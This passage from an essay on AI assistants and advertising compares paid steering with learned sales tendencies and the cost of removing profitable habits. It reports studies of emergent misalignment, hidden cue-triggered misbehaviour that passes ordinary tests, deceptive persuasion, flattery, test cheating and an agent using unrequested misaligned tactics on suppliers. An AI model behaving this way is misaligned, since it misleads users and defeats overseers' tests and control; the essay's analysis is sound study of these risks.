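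Training a model to sell honestly is probably much safer than training it to sell dishonestly. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) notes that harmless versions of the same datasets do not produce comparable misalignment. It also cites tests of several techniques meant to keep the bad behaviour narrow, none of which worked perfectly, so a company that trained its model to lie about mattresses could not be sure that the model would be honest about everything else.

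### Telling paid steering from accidental steering

Suppose an auditor finds that an assistant recommends one Lisbon hotel chain more often than its prices and reviews justify. The chain may have paid for this, the assistant's operator may own part of the chain, or the chain may have planted flattering text on web pages that the assistant reads. Qiu and Mei point out that these kinds of influence look similar from outside but need different responses. Paid influence calls for disclosure, self-dealing for competition law, and planted text for better security. Training on bookings might also have taught the model to favour the chain without anyone intending it, and the operator would then have to retrain the model.

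Paid steering makes accidental steering harder to notice. Suppose the auditor tests 1,000 brands and the assistant favours ten of them by accident. If nobody can pay for a recommendation, the auditor finds ten favoured brands, and each one results from a fault. If another 190 brands have paid, the auditor finds 200, and only one in 20 results from a fault. Users are worse off than the auditor because they see one answer at a time and may assume that somebody paid. The company's own staff could make the same assumption and stop investigating.

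However, unlike a learned tendency, payment leaves contracts, invoices and instructions. If the company gave the auditor a list of its sponsors, the auditor could rule out the 190 and investigate the rest. The company could also switch off every paid intervention and test the assistant again. The confusion therefore comes mostly from secrecy, and the law could require records. The major assistants also mostly keep ads separate from the answer, so favouritism in the answer should still raise suspicion. The argument is plausible, but the market barely exists yet, and no one appears to have tested how often auditors would confuse paid favouritism with a learned tendency.

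### The cost of removing a profitable habit

The hook also shows what a company might lose by fixing its model. With a billion users each having two conversations a week, ChatGPT would have 104 billion conversations a year, which would bring in roughly $2 billion at about 2 cents of ad revenue each. A hook that works on everyone adds 10 return visits per 100 conversations. If each visit is one conversation, that is worth about $208 million a year, or a tenth of the ad revenue. A hook that works only on the 2% is worth about $17 million. The widespread habit is therefore easy to see, but removing it would lose the company much more revenue. The targeted habit is easy to miss, but it brings in so little that a company that knowingly kept it could hardly claim to need the money.

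Wei and colleagues measured a similar tradeoff. Their penalty for forbidden tactics cut the smaller model's gain in persuasiveness from about three quarters to about a quarter, although the instructions also differed somewhat. The penalty reduced bullying more than it reduced false statements. A sales team that compared the two versions by results alone would choose the one without the penalty, which made more false statements.

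Better methods can reduce the loss. Training first on honest arguments raised the larger model's gain under the penalty from 26% to 48.5%. Companies also have reasons other than revenue to remove a habit. OpenAI withdrew its most flattering GPT-4o update within days, although tests had linked it to more daily use. But that habit was public and embarrassing, so the episode is weaker evidence of what a company would do with a profitable habit that only its own staff had noticed.

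### Where the two risks part

A company can delete a sponsor's instruction or close an ad slot in minutes, but it is less clear whether it can remove a tendency the model has learned. Wang and colleagues took a model that training on insecure code had made misaligned and trained it on about 120 examples of secure code, after which only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. Training on correct health advice worked nearly as well. But *Conditional misalignment* (2026) found that three common remedies could hide the problem instead of removing it. These were diluting the bad data with good data, training the model afterwards on helpful and honest answers, and inoculation prompting, which explicitly asks for the bad behaviour during training so that the model ties it to the request. The models could then pass ordinary tests and still misbehave as broadly as before when a prompt contained a particular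 cue. For a sales assistant, the cue might be something as common as a question about price, though nobody has tested this.

This difference favours ads over commercial training. A company that keeps its ads in a separate system can earn money from them without training its assistant to sell, as long as it also doesn't use revenue or visits to choose between model versions.

Advertising could also bring more scrutiny. Advertisers want to know that their ads reached real people and did not appear beside appalling content, and regulators have long experience with misleading ads. Either might demand audits that a subscription company would not face. But an advertiser's audit would probably check only the ad's surroundings and results, and an advertiser has little reason to complain about a model that is too good at selling. Regulators are better placed to look for harm to users, especially if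 they examine what a feature did as well as what the company intended.

Refusing ads does not prevent unintended goals. ChatGPT had no ads when it learned to flatter its users. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4o became misaligned after training on wrong advice unrelated to advertising. The model that learned to cheat was being trained to pass coding tests, and a company without ads has good reason to train for coding because it is a large part of what businesses pay AI companies for.

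One of these risks can even reduce the other. A company that wants to exploit its customers needs a model it can control, and a model that suggests robbing banks is useless to it. Nobody can reliably confine trained dishonesty to one subject, so such a company has a selfish reason to put its sales pitch in a prompt rather than train its model to lie. Its customers would be no better off, but the model would be less likely to develop goals the company did not choose.

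### Serving the owner too well, or serving nobody

A model that recommends an expensive flight because its prompt names a sponsor is doing what its owner wants. A model can also do what its owner wants by going beyond its instructions. Wei and colleagues cite a test by Andon Labs in which Claude Opus 5 ran a simulated vending business and used misaligned tactics on suppliers to get lower prices. Nobody asked for those tactics, but an unscrupulous owner would be pleased with the result. But no owner wants a model to say goodbye to someone who has typed gibberish, or to recommend bank robbery after training on car repairs.

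One way to distinguish an unintended goal from firm-designed exploitation is to ask whether the company would keep the behaviour if it fully understood the effects and expected no punishment. The hook begins as an unintended goal, but it becomes firm-designed exploitation if the company learns of the harm and keeps the hook for the extra visits, even though the model has not changed.

The remedies can also conflict. Better control over what a model learns would reduce unintended goals, but it would also help an exploitative owner train a model that reliably follows its orders. Users need a model that refuses some of those orders, as Claude did when its prompt told it to promote payday lenders. Developers have to train a model to refuse, and they cannot yet fully predict what else it will learn from that training.
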